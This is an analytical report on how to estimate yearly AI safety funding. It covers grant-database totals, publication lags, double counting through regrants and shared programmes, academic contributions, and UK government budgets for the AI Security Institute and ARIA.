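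Counting these rounds is easier to justify than counting Anthropic's in one respect, because the startups don't spend most of their money on building ever more capable general models. But much of their work is ordinary commercial security, such as protecting a business's AI software from attackers, which fits a broad scope. An analyst using a narrow scope might include only Goodfire, or Goodfire and Gray Swan, which would reduce the $268 million to between $50 million and $90 million.

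The startups' investors also bought stakes in the companies, as FTX did. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, bought Protect AI for $634.5 million, almost six times what the startup had raised. Some of the money Protect AI raised will have gone to sales and marketing. An analyst who wants to include the startups in a yearly total should estimate what each one spent on safety research that year rather than count its funding round.

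## 2023 and 2024: totals built from grant databases

The $111 million total for 2024 comes from an overview of AI safety funding first published in July 2023 and updated with 2024 figures in January 2025. At the time, it was the most detailed public estimate based on adding up grants. Its author wanted to help people find funding for their research.

### How the overview adds up grants

The overview has a narrow scope, so it leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and job losses. The method has five steps:

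1. Collect the public grant lists of Open Philanthropy and the other main funds.
2. Keep the grants for AI safety.
3. Remove Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF to avoid double counting.
4. Add up the remaining grants by year, with multi-year grants counted in full at the start.
5. Add rough figures for funders that have no usable list.

Classifying the grants takes the most judgement. Open Philanthropy sorts its grants by focus area, but these areas don't match the boundaries of AI safety. For example, it gave about $1.04 million to ARENA, which trains engineers to work on AI alignment, and filed the grant under capacity building for global catastrophic risks, so an analyst who counts only the AI category would miss it.

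The LTFF and SFF fund several causes, so the overview sometimes counts only a share of their totals. It estimates that two-thirds of the LTFF's $6.67 million in 2023 went to AI safety. Its SFF figure for 2024 is also exactly two-thirds of everything SFF gave, which suggests the author used the same share.

A few large grants strongly affect the totals. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but its average was $1.67 million. In 2023 it gave $6.9 million to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, $4.0 million to the Center for AI Safety and $2.6 million to EleutherAI, an open research group. Together, these were almost 30% of the $46 million that the overview counts for Open Philanthropy that year. The LTFF's median grant was only $25,000. Missing ten average Open Philanthropy grants would lower the 2024 total by 15%, compared with about 0.2% for ten typical LTFF grants.

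To make the trend easier to see, the overview's author also calculated a moving average:

**Smoothed total = 0.4 × this year's total + 0.6 × last year's smoothed total**

Smoothing spreads large grants over later years without requiring the analyst to look up how long each one lasts. An $11 million grant adds $4.4 million to the smoothed total in its first year, $2.6 million in its second and $1.6 million in its third. If the recipient spends the money evenly over five years, $2.2 million a year would be more accurate. The smoothed line is better than the raw totals for judging the funding trend, but it still puts too much of a long grant in the early years.

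### The 2024 total line by line

Just over half of the $111.2 million comes from adding up Open Philanthropy's listed grants. The evidence for the other lines varies:

| Funder or programme | 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6M | Listed grants |
| SFF | $13.2M | Two-thirds of $19.86M in grants for all causes |
| National Science Foundation | $10.0M | Announced $20M programme, divided over two years |
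| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9M | Announced $10M programme, probably adjusted to actual awards |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | $5.0M | Estimated from grant programmes announced that year |
| LTFF | $4.0M | About three-quarters of $5.4M in grants for all causes |
| AI Safety Fund | $3.0M | Part of an announced $10M fund, method not given |
| Manifund | $1.5M | Method not given |
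| Other | $1.0M | Rough allowance |
| **Total** | **$111.2M** | |

Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the programme run by the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds university research. OpenAI gave the Superalignment grants to outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

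The guessed shares for SFF and the LTFF have only a modest effect on the total. The two funds gave $25.3 million to all causes in 2024, and the overview counts $17.2 million of that as AI safety funding. The total would be $106.6 million if only half of their money went to AI safety and $119.3 million if all of it did.

Leaving out a funder can make a larger difference. The overview does not list Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Its author considered Longview a smaller funder and thought much of its money came from Open Philanthropy. But Manifund reports that Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, which suggests $20 million to $30 million for 2024. If the overview had not already counted half of that money, its total should be about 10% higher.

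### Little growth among the main funders

Open Philanthropy's figure rose by $17.6 million between 2023 and 2024, but SFF's fell by almost as much. Four funders that the overview describes in both years gave nearly the same amount altogether:

| AI safety grants ($M) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46.0 | 63.6 |
| SFF | 30.0 | 13.2 |
| LTFF | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| National Science Foundation | 10.0 | 10.0 |
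| **Total for the four** | **90.3** | **90.8** |

Classification alone cannot explain the fall at SFF. Even if every SFF grant in 2024 had been for AI safety, the fund would have given the field a third less than in 2023.

Whether the wider total rose from 2023 to 2024 depends on which year the two company-funded programmes are counted in. The Frontier Model Forum announced its $10 million fund in October 2023, and OpenAI announced its $10 million programme that December. The overview's table puts $12.9 million of this money in 2024. Adding that to the four funders' total gives a rise from $90.3 million in 2023 to $103.7 million in 2024. Counting the full $20 million in 2023 would instead give a fall from $110.3 million to $90.8 million.

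Publication lag may also have left the 2024 column less complete than the one for 2023. The flat total is therefore weak evidence that funding stopped growing. It does show that the $111.2 million depends heavily on new programmes, some of them short-lived.

### Why a forecast for 2024 was $189 million

Before the overview had figures for 2024, one of its readers used an earlier version and a few other sources to forecast that year's funding. The forecast came to $189 million, or $77.8 million more than the later count. The table matches the lines as closely as possible:

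| Source of money ($M) | Forecast | Later count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | 30.0 | not counted | −30.0 |
| FLI | 30.0 | 5.0 | −25.0 |
| UK government taskforce | 20.0 | not counted | −20.0 |
| Open Philanthropy | 80.0 | 63.6 | −16.4 |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through SFF | 20.0 | 13.2 | −6.8 |
| Company-funded grants to outsiders | not counted | 12.9 | +12.9 |
| National Science Foundation | 5.0 | 10.0 | +5.0 |
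| LTFF | 2.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Manifund | not counted | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Smaller donors and other funders | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | **189.0** | **111.2** | **−77.8** |

Almost two-thirds of the gap comes from the company teams and the UK taskforce, which don't appear in the later count. The company figure is close to the overview's staff-cost estimate of $32 million, which its author kept separate from the grants. The reader counted the taskforce's £100 million as $20 million a year without knowing how long the money would last.

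The forecast, in turn, has no line for OpenAI's grants or the AI Safety Fund. Without any of these items, the forecast falls to $139 million and the count to $98.3 million. FLI accounts for $25 million of the remaining $40.7 million difference.

In 2021, FLI received a cryptocurrency donation that the overview values at $665 million. The reader took the value as $600 million, assumed that FLI could get $300 million for it, and spread that over ten years, for an estimate of $30 million a year. Another reader assumed that FLI would spend 10% a year of a gift worth more than $500 million, which gives at least $50 million a year. Neither calculation used information about FLI's plans for 2024. The first reader expected the real figure to be far below $30 million because FLI didn't seem to know how to spend the money.

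The $5 million in the later count is better evidence, although it comes from FLI's announcements. FLI had not yet published a summary of its 2024 grants like the one for 2023. It had also contributed to earlier SFF grant rounds, and any money it gave that way in 2024 could already be counted under SFF.

Some of the smaller differences between the two tables come from how they count money that Open Philanthropy gave to other funders. The forecast includes only the LTFF spending that Open Philanthropy did not fund, while the later count includes all the LTFF's AI grants and subtracts Open Philanthropy's contribution from the Open Philanthropy line. The later count's $5 million for the National Science Foundation may also exclude Open Philanthropy's contribution, but the reader did not explain the figure.

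The reader estimated Open Philanthropy's own giving at $80 million by projecting its past giving forward. The count came to only $63.6 million, but it was made in January 2025, when Open Philanthropy had probably not finished listing its 2024 grants.

### Grants that appear late or never

Until mid-2025, Open Philanthropy wrote a short web page about most of its grants. According to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff drafted the text, the person who had investigated the grant approved it, and the recipient sometimes reviewed it too. Recipients could ask to delay publication, for example until they had a website ready, and staff backlogs sometimes delayed it as well.

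Its successor has replaced the individual pages with shorter database entries. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* states that entries typically appear within a few months of the grant, although Coefficient sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first.

A simple model shows how much a delay of a few months matters. Suppose a funder makes grants evenly through the year and lists each one *m* months later. An analyst who checks the list at the end of the year misses the last *m* months of grants, so the corrected total is:

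**Corrected total = listed total × 12 ÷ (12 − *m*)**

For the overview's 2024 figures, the correction gives:

| Publication lag | Open Philanthropy | Whole 2024 total |
|---|---|---|
| None | $63.6M | $111.2M |
| 1 month | $69.4M | $117.0M |
| 2 months | $76.3M | $123.9M |
| 3 months | $84.8M | $132.4M |
| 4 months | $95.4M | $143.0M |

Grants don't arrive evenly, and a count in January would include a few that the model treats as missing. Still, the range is plausible. Open Philanthropy's AI total for 2021 rose by 27% after the end of February 2022. The same rise would bring the 2024 figure to about $81 million, almost exactly the reader's forecast.

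Open Philanthropy's own account of 2024 also suggests that the $63.6 million was too low. Berger (2025), who runs the organization, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research that year. If the database had included all those grants in January 2025, only about $14 million of the overview's figure would be left for everything else. But Open Philanthropy was also funding work on national policy, industry self-governance, international coordination and forecasting. Probably either the database was missing some grants or the overview left out much of the policy work.

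Some of Open Philanthropy's grants never appear in its database. It keeps some private for safety or privacy reasons, or because publicity could help a recipient's political opponents. AI policy groups may have needed that protection more often in 2024, when, according to Berger, an organised lobby against AI safety regulation emerged. The database also generally leaves out money that Open Philanthropy directs on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. These other donors supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed for all causes in 2024. Berger called the database an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of Open Philanthropy's work and considered closing it.

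These omissions help explain why Coefficient's later figure of $168 million for 2024 is $104 million higher than the overview's. A four-month lag would account for about $32 million of the difference. The rest must come from the wider scope of Coefficient's figure, unpublished grants and perhaps other donors' money, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

Jacco's later recount, *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, added up giving across effective altruism. It also revised Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 upwards to allow for grants that were still to be published and those that never would be, but it doesn't show how many grants were published late. A commenter thought the database might be missing as much as half of the 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes pandemics as well as AI.

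The real 2024 total was therefore probably well above $63.6 million, though the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. The $46 million estimate for 2023 is harder to check because it may date from early 2024 or from an update in January 2025. An early 2024 estimate would probably have a similar gap, whereas by January 2025 the database would already have included most late entries.

Correcting only the latest years creates a new problem for measuring growth because, as Jacco warned, the revised figures aren't comparable with earlier ones, which include only published grants. An analyst can avoid this by comparing counts made at the same point after each year ends, such as the 2023 total counted in January 2024 and the 2024 total counted in January 2025. Both would be too low, but by more similar amounts.

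Repeating the counts has become easier since *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a website that collects major funders' published grants with a script that takes seconds to run. But the script can miss grants that funders have published. When the site opened in February 2026, a user found that it listed no Coefficient grants after September, although Coefficient's own pages did. Foerster fixed the error the same day. Anyone relying on the site before then could have mistaken the gap for a publication lag or a sudden fall in funding.

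### How much universities contribute

Grant databases also miss most university research that governments and universities fund. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that this work might contribute about as much as the researchers and organisations dedicated to AI safety. Few academics were trying to control very advanced AI, but many worked on related problems, such as making models reliable or understanding their decisions. Even if little of that work helped, its total contribution could be large because there was so much of it.

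Leech started with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated the share of their work that was relevant:

**Relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)**

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safe. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps with current safety, and SL is the part of current safety research that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech excluded the best-known university centres for AI safety because he counted them with the dedicated organisations. He then discounted the result by 80%, so five units of related academic work counted as one unit of dedicated work.

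The values in this example are illustrative, not Leech's. If there are 90,000 researchers, C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 researchers. After the 80% discount, they contribute as much as 117 dedicated researchers. That is close to the roughly 110 researchers in a review of the field's work in 2019, most of them in or near the dedicated community. If SL is 1% instead of 10%, the academic contribution falls to about 12 researchers.

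Those who replied to Leech mainly disputed the discount. One commenter argued that alignment probably needs people who are deliberately working on it, and that research with other goals would do little for the core problems. He thought the dedicated groups produced about 70% of the value. If an 80% discount makes the contributions of dedicated groups and other research equal, a 70:30 split implies a discount of about 91%.

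The same commenter pointed out that Leech's list of nine useful academic contributions covered about two decades, and considered two pieces of dedicated work from 2019 alone more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he had come across. Another commenter compared Leech's argument to treating animal welfare as well funded because many academics study animals.

There are also reasons to use a smaller discount. Universities have more senior researchers who can train newcomers, and professors can influence students and governments. Leech left these benefits out of his model. He was confident that the academic contribution was notable, but had little confidence in the exact figures.

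The effect on a funding total is easiest to see by setting dedicated funding at $100 million, roughly the 2024 total without the National Science Foundation. If an 80% discount makes the contributions equal, the academic work is worth $500 million before the discount:

| Discount on academic work | Academic contribution | Combined total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250M | $350M |
| 80%, as in Leech's model | $100M | $200M |
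| 91%, implied by the 70:30 split | about $43M | about $143M |
| 95% | $25M | $125M |
| 99% | $5M | $105M |
| 99.8% | $1M | $101M |

This assumes that academic research and dedicated funding grew at the same rate after 2020. The overview itself estimated about $1 million a year for universities, excluding the National Science Foundation programme, within a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The author chose a figure near the bottom because most of the university groups working directly on AI safety already received money from Open Philanthropy and similar funders, whose grants were included in the total.

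Counts of published papers support Leech's view that much related work takes place elsewhere. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown, found about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or about 5,000 a year. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers gender bias and algorithmic fairness, which a narrow count would leave out, as well as data poisoning and explainable machine learning. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported an especially large increase in 2023.

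Safety research at major AI conferences has also spread beyond the dedicated groups. In one count, known safety organisations or funders supported five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of 954 in the incomplete data for 2026. The count misses some support from these groups, and the other papers include work by companies as well as universities. Even so, the overview's $1 million would be far too low for a broad scope, at only $200 for each article ETO counts per year.

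Leech's discounted figure should not be added to a grant total because it estimates how much useful work academics do, while a grant total measures money regardless of how useful the work is. A spending estimate should instead count the full cost of academic projects within its scope, excluding those the listed funders already support.

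## Regrants and shared funding: how the same dollar is counted twice

An analyst who adds up more funders' lists will miss less money but will probably count more of it more than once. AI safety funders fund each other, contribute to the same programmes and advise the same donors, and each may report the full amount. If a dollar appears on three lists, the total is two dollars too high.

### Open Philanthropy and the LTFF

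EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation in effective altruism, runs the LTFF and three other funds. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. It paid through awards to EA Funds, which the LTFF shared with the EA Infrastructure Fund, a fund for projects that support the effective altruism community:

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
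| February 2022 | $7.78M | Regrants over two years |
| February 2023 | $3.15M | Regrants, and $150,000 for running costs |
| May 2023 | $3.37M | Regrants and running costs |
| December 2023 | $5.03M | Regrants and running costs |

An analyst counts the LTFF's part of this money twice by adding Open Philanthropy's full list to the LTFF's. On Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page, the LTFF reports passing on donations made through Manifund and matching money from Open Philanthropy. A donor's gift to Manifund could therefore be counted three times, on the donor's own list, Manifund's and the LTFF's.

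An analyst can't avoid double counting simply by leaving out the LTFF, because the total would then miss money from other donors. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a promise to give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. The LTFF had reached that limit by 21 December, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). Reaching it required $1.75 million from other donors.

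### The LTFF's double count for 2023

The LTFF granted $6.67 million in 2023. About two-thirds of that, or $4.45 million, was for AI safety, which leaves $2.22 million for other causes. The overview of the field's funding puts the LTFF's income from Open Philanthropy that year at $3.1 million. This money went into the same pool as everyone else's, so there is no way to tell which grants it paid for. The simplest rule is to assume that the LTFF spent every donor's money in the same proportions:

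**Double count = Open Philanthropy's contribution × AI safety share = $3.1M × 2/3 = $2.07M**

Between $0.88 million and $3.1 million is counted twice, depending on which grants Open Philanthropy's money is assumed to have funded. If the money went to AI safety first, all $3.1 million is counted twice. If it went to other causes first, it paid for all $2.22 million of the grants to those causes, and only the remaining $0.88 million went to AI safety.

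| Where the $3.1M went | To AI safety, counted twice | To other causes | Other donors' money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as all grants | $2.07M | $1.03M | $2.38M |
| AI safety first | $3.10M | $0 | $1.35M |
| Other causes first | $0.88M | $2.22M | $3.57M |

The proportional figure is 2.3% of the $90.3 million that the four main funders gave to AI safety in 2023, with a lower limit of 1.0% and an upper limit of 3.4%.

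These figures assume that the LTFF spent Open Philanthropy's money in the year it arrived. That is reasonable for most of 2023. According to Bergal and colleagues, the LTFF was spending about $1 million a month in the spring and had $993,000 in reserve in early July. But it could hardly have spent much of the December award before 2024.

The $3.1 million is uncertain. It is close to Open Philanthropy's February 2023 award, but two funds shared that award and two more later in the year. The three awards total $11.5 million, and their public descriptions don't show how the funds divided the money. On the other hand, $3.1 million is 46% of what the LTFF granted in 2023, almost the same as Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's funding in 2022. Even if the real contribution was much larger, the double count for 2023 could not exceed the $4.45 million that the LTFF granted for AI safety, which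 is 4.9% of the four funders' total.

The amount to subtract also depends on how much of the contribution the analyst has included in Open Philanthropy's line:

| Amount in Open Philanthropy's line | Sum with the LTFF's AI grants | Subtract | Corrected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $3.1M | $7.55M | $3.10M | $4.45M |
| Two-thirds of it | $6.52M | $2.07M | $4.45M |
| None of it | $4.45M | $0 | $4.45M |

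In the first row, the analyst subtracts the full $3.1 million even if some of it funded other causes, because that part doesn't belong in an AI safety total either.

The last row matters because Open Philanthropy did not file these awards under AI risk. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists the February 2023 award under growing the effective altruism community. An analyst who adds up only the AI category therefore has nothing to subtract. Subtracting $3.1 million anyway would make the total too low by that amount, a larger error than the proportional double count.

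### Private money in public programmes

Open Philanthropy also gave $5 million to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a research programme included in the overview's 2023 and 2024 totals. Open Philanthropy filed this grant under risks from advanced AI, so a total for that category includes it. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), lists a budget of $20 million over two years. Adding the two figures gives $25 million, but researchers could receive only $20 million.

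The overlap is easy to miss because NSF ran the programme and chose the projects, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe the review. NSF announced the first $10.9 million, for 11 projects, as its own investment, though it named both organisations as partners. If Open Philanthropy's money was spread evenly over the programme, it supplied about $2.7 million of those awards. NSF also required researchers to acknowledge both sources in their papers, so a list built from papers' funding statements could include one award under two funders.

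The overview counts the full $10 million a year for NSF and describes a deduction only for the LTFF, so it has probably counted Open Philanthropy's $5 million grant to the NSF programme twice somewhere in its yearly totals. A total of all funding should count the programme at $20 million and leave out that grant, while a figure for US government spending alone should count $15 million.

Company money can enter public programmes in the same way. The Alignment Project is a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute set up in 2025 with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the fund. The grant paid for more projects in the existing funding round rather than a new programme.

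The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) confirms that the fund's £27 million total includes OpenAI's £5.6 million grant. Adding the grant again would give £32.6 million, which is 21% too high. A search for matching amounts wouldn't find this duplicate, because OpenAI announced its grant in dollars and the institute reported it in pounds.

Other contributions to the fund are harder to subtract from the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists the science foundation Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as backers, but the government does not give the size of either contribution. Both are also counted separately in the list of funders that adds up to about $550 million for 2025.

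It is still possible to put upper limits on the amounts. The Tactical Opportunities Fund joined when the Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the increase, so the Tactical Opportunities Fund can have given no more than about £6.4 million. It probably gave much less, because Microsoft and three other new backers joined at the same time. Schmidt Sciences was one of the original backers, so its share is known only to be part of the first £15 million or so, unless it added more later.

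### Gifts that an adviser and a donor both report

Longview Philanthropy, the adviser to wealthy donors that the overview left out, runs its own funds and also recommends gifts that donors make themselves. Longview reported in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it directed over $50 million in 2025 through both routes, and later raised that figure to over $60 million. Its public fund received only $1.5 million that year, from 2,171 donors. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* page reports that this private fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Most of the $60 million must therefore have come through later payments, other private funds and gifts that donors made on Longview's advice.

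When a donor follows Longview Philanthropy's advice, both can count the gift, so a list with separate lines for the donor and Longview would include it twice. After the grant, Longview expects the recipient to answer questions from either Longview or the donor.

Open Philanthropy recommends grants that Good Ventures then pays for. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* page both list the December 2023 award to EA Funds at $5,026,513. An analyst who added the grants listed on both websites to those made by the two funds could count much of this money three times. The duplicate between the websites is easy to find because the recipient and amount are identical. Duplicates involving Longview are much harder to spot because it sends the reports on its private funds only to donors.

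Some analysts count less of the money that advisers direct than the advisers do. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* puts Longview at about $30 million for 2025, half of Longview's own figure. An earlier edition, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025), counted only money that donors paid into an organisation's own accounts. If the 2026 edition uses the same rule, it leaves out gifts that went straight from donors to recipients, which could explain the difference. The lower figure is less likely to double-count gifts when combined with donors' own lists, although donors might also list what they paid into Longview's funds.

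Subtracting everything Open Philanthropy has given Longview would remove too much from the total. Open Philanthropy lists $16.0 million of general support for Longview in October 2024. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy* page shows that an earlier $4.0 million was for operational costs, such as the staff who advise donors. Those donors' gifts are separate from Open Philanthropy's grants.

The published grants therefore support the overview author's belief that Open Philanthropy supplied much of the money for Longview's running costs but not much of the money for the gifts it directs. Leaving Longview out of the 2024 total probably removed much more real funding than double-counted funding.

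### Removing the overlap

An analyst can count only the original donors, count only the final recipients, or add up all the lists and subtract known transfers. Each method needs different data:

| Method | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original donors only | Every donor's gifts and their final use | Small and anonymous donors |
| Final recipients only | Every recipient's income, or every final grant | Private grants, money that funds haven't yet spent |
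| Subtract known transfers | All the lists, and payments between funders | Overlaps that funders don't disclose |

In the LTFF example, counting only the original donors would require knowing who gave to the fund and how much. An analyst who knew only about Open Philanthropy would count its full $3.1 million, although about a third of that probably went to other causes, and would miss about $2.4 million that other donors gave for AI safety.

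Counting what recipients received avoids both problems, because the analyst can classify each project and doesn't need to know who first gave the money. But the analyst has to use payments rather than recommendations. From May 2023 to March 2024, the LTFF recommended $6.29 million in grants but paid out $5.36 million, 15% less (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*).

Recipients' accounts are also hard to collect. A commenter on Jacco's recount of effective altruism funding suggested building the total from charities' own figures. Tyler, who had made an earlier count in *Historical EA funding data* (2022), replied that the data was much harder to get than expected. Tyler had also suggested the project to a few people, who showed little interest.

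Subtracting transfers is more practical, but the result depends on which entry the analyst removes. Jacco deleted Open Philanthropy's grants when they also appeared in the database of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money for many donors. Tyler had removed the overlap from GiveWell's figures instead in an earlier count and, as far as Jacco could tell, had dropped every grant that listed Open Philanthropy as a donor, even if others had also contributed.

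Suppose GiveWell lists a $10 million grant, with $4 million from Open Philanthropy and $6 million from other donors:

| Entry removed | Open Philanthropy's list | GiveWell's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4M | $10M | $14M |
| Open Philanthropy's payment | $0 | $10M | $10M |
| The whole GiveWell grant | $4M | $0 | $4M |

An analyst who removes the first donor's payment gets the right total without working out who paid for what. This also helps with multi-year awards. Good Ventures lists the $7.78 million for EA Funds in February 2022 as a two-year award. The analyst can delete it from Open Philanthropy's 2022 line and count each regrant in the year the LTFF made it, without guessing how the fund divided the money between the two years.

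Deleting the whole award works only if the count includes every fund that received part of it. If the count includes the LTFF but not the EA Infrastructure Fund, the deletion also removes money that was counted only once, so the analyst has to estimate the LTFF's share or ask EA Funds for it.

For most yearly totals, the best method is to subtract known transfers from the first donor's figure and give a range for the overlaps that funders don't disclose. Adding up spending from recipients' accounts would be better, but too many organisations' accounts are currently unavailable.

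### How large the error can be

An analyst can bound the error without tracing every payment. A dollar can be counted twice only if it is listed under an organisation that passes on or directs another listed funder's money. In the $550 million list for 2025, the small regranting funds account for about $20 million and Longview for $60 million. The larger funders on the list mostly give their own main donors' money.

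| Money that also appears in another line | Double count | Share of the 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| 46% of the small funds' money, as at the LTFF in 2023 | $9M | 2% |
| All of the small funds' money | $20M | 4% |
| All of the small funds' and Longview's money | $80M | 15% |

Even in the last row, about $470 million would remain. The real error is probably much closer to the first two rows, since the last row is correct only if every donor who gave through Longview has a separate line in the list, and many of Longview's clients are private individuals.

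Double counting could become more important in 2026. The same list includes $350 million that Longview is expected to direct, almost a fifth of the roughly $1.8 billion total. It also includes $20 million from Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme whose first backers include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF. Money from all three also appears in other lines of the list.

For the years up to 2025, overlaps between funders are too small to explain the large differences between published totals. They also cannot explain the $104 million gap between Coefficient's own figure for 2024 and the overview's, because both figures cover only Coefficient.

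Double counting also cannot explain why one forecast for 2024 was $189 million but the later count was only $111 million. The count already excludes the LTFF money. Its other likely overlaps are the $5 million for NSF, up to $1.5 million at Manifund and up to $5 million that the Future of Life Institute might have given through SFF. Removing all $11.5 million would reduce the count to about $100 million and widen the gap.

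Scope has a much larger effect. Excluding company safety teams, which cost about $32 million by the overview's estimate, lowered the 2024 total by almost three times as much as removing all those overlaps would.

Double counting is also far too small to explain the jump from $111 million in 2024 to $550 million in 2025. Even the lowest corrected figure for 2025, $470 million, is more than four times the 2024 total. But the 2025 list has a broader scope, and part of Longview's $60 million paid for work on nuclear weapons. A comparison of the two years should exclude that money even if no other funder reported it.

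## Government money since 2023

Most of the totals so far include very little government money. The $111 million for 2024 includes one US research programme but no public institute, and Manifund's list for 2025 also leaves out the institutes. Yet Britain alone budgeted £66 million (about $88 million) for its AI Security Institute in 2025–26, more than the $63.6 million the overview lists for Open Philanthropy in 2024.

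Public money, much like a private grant, passes through stages. Budgeted money is what a government plans to spend, awarded money has a named recipient, and spent money appears in a public body's accounts. Few programmes have a figure for all three, so a yearly total has to combine figures from different stages.

This section converts pounds at $1.34, the rate implied when Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026. British financial years run from April to March, and the comparisons below treat 2025–26 as 2025.

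### Britain's AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million in start-up funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a small internal team that would study the most advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The £100 million was a multi-year budget. It more likely covered two years than five, because the institute had a separate allocation by 2025–26. Over two years, it comes to £50 million a year for 2023–24 and 2024–25, which is plausible given the £66 million that followed. Over five years, it would be £20 million a year.

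The later figures are firmer because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the institute belongs to, has published its research budgets up to 2029–30. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The department's allocations for 2025–26 also give £66 million.

In its press release about these budgets, the UK government gave the institute's funding as £240 million, the sum for all four years. To turn that into a yearly figure in dollars, an analyst divides by the number of years and then converts:

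**£240 million ÷ 4 years = £60 million a year; £60 million × 1.34 = $80 million a year**

The institute's yearly funding fell by 9%, before adjusting for inflation, to £60 million. The £240 million is a multi-year total, and treating it as a yearly budget would make funding appear to have almost quadrupled. DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough to maintain the institute's current operations.

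In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes this as additional investment but gives no yearly figure. If the institute receives it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year, or $134 million. If the money has to last for five years, the budget will be £84 million a year while the current plans run. The announcement does give a yearly figure, £10 million, for research on how AI will affect jobs.

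Some smaller announcements probably describe money already in the institute's budget. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the government offered up to £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI's effects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The institute ran that programme, so adding the grants to its budget would probably count them twice.

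All these figures for the institute are budgets, and it may spend less. DSIT warned that its plans were a guide and might not match final spending, partly because it can move money between years and programmes. For comparison, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, was allowed to spend £184 million in 2025–26 and spent £152 million, 17% less. The same shortfall at the institute would reduce its £66 million to about £55 million. The institute's actual shortfall is probably smaller, because DSIT tries to spend as close to its budget as possible, while ARIA deliberately does not.

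### Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project

ARIA's own work on AI safety shows that a large announcement can be slow to turn into spending. Its Safeguarded AI programme funds mathematical methods to guarantee that an AI system will behave safely. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes the programme as backed by £59 million. Nine research teams across Britain, two of them led from Oxford, were working on one part of it.

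The money actually spent is in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026), which the National Audit Office audited. The accounts have a line for Mathematics for Safe AI, the wider research area that contains Safeguarded AI:

| Year | Spent on Mathematics for Safe AI | Share of the £59M |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | £2.3M | 4% |
| 2025–26 | £14.6M | 25% |
| **Both years** | **£16.9M** | **29%** |

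Spreading the £59 million evenly over four years gives £14.8 million a year, which is almost exactly right for 2025–26 but more than six times the actual figure for the year before. Annualising gives a reasonable average for a programme but often misses its slow start.

ARIA records a cost when a team does the work, even if ARIA has not yet paid the invoice, so its figure is one of the best available measures of AI safety work in a single year. CEA used a similar rule for its first totals. ARIA's figure excludes its own staff and running costs. Adding a proportional share of those would raise the 2025–26 figure from £14.6 million to about £17.2 million.

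The rest of the £59 million may not go to the teams ARIA first had in mind. ARIA had planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the total, to a single nonprofit that would develop the machine learning for the programme. It paid for a first phase, in which up to five teams spent three and a half months on full proposals, and then cancelled that part of the programme. ARIA can also end any of its research agreements with 60 days' notice, so even a signed contract is weaker evidence of future spending than it seems. At the end of March 2026, it had £370 million still to pay under such agreements across all its research.

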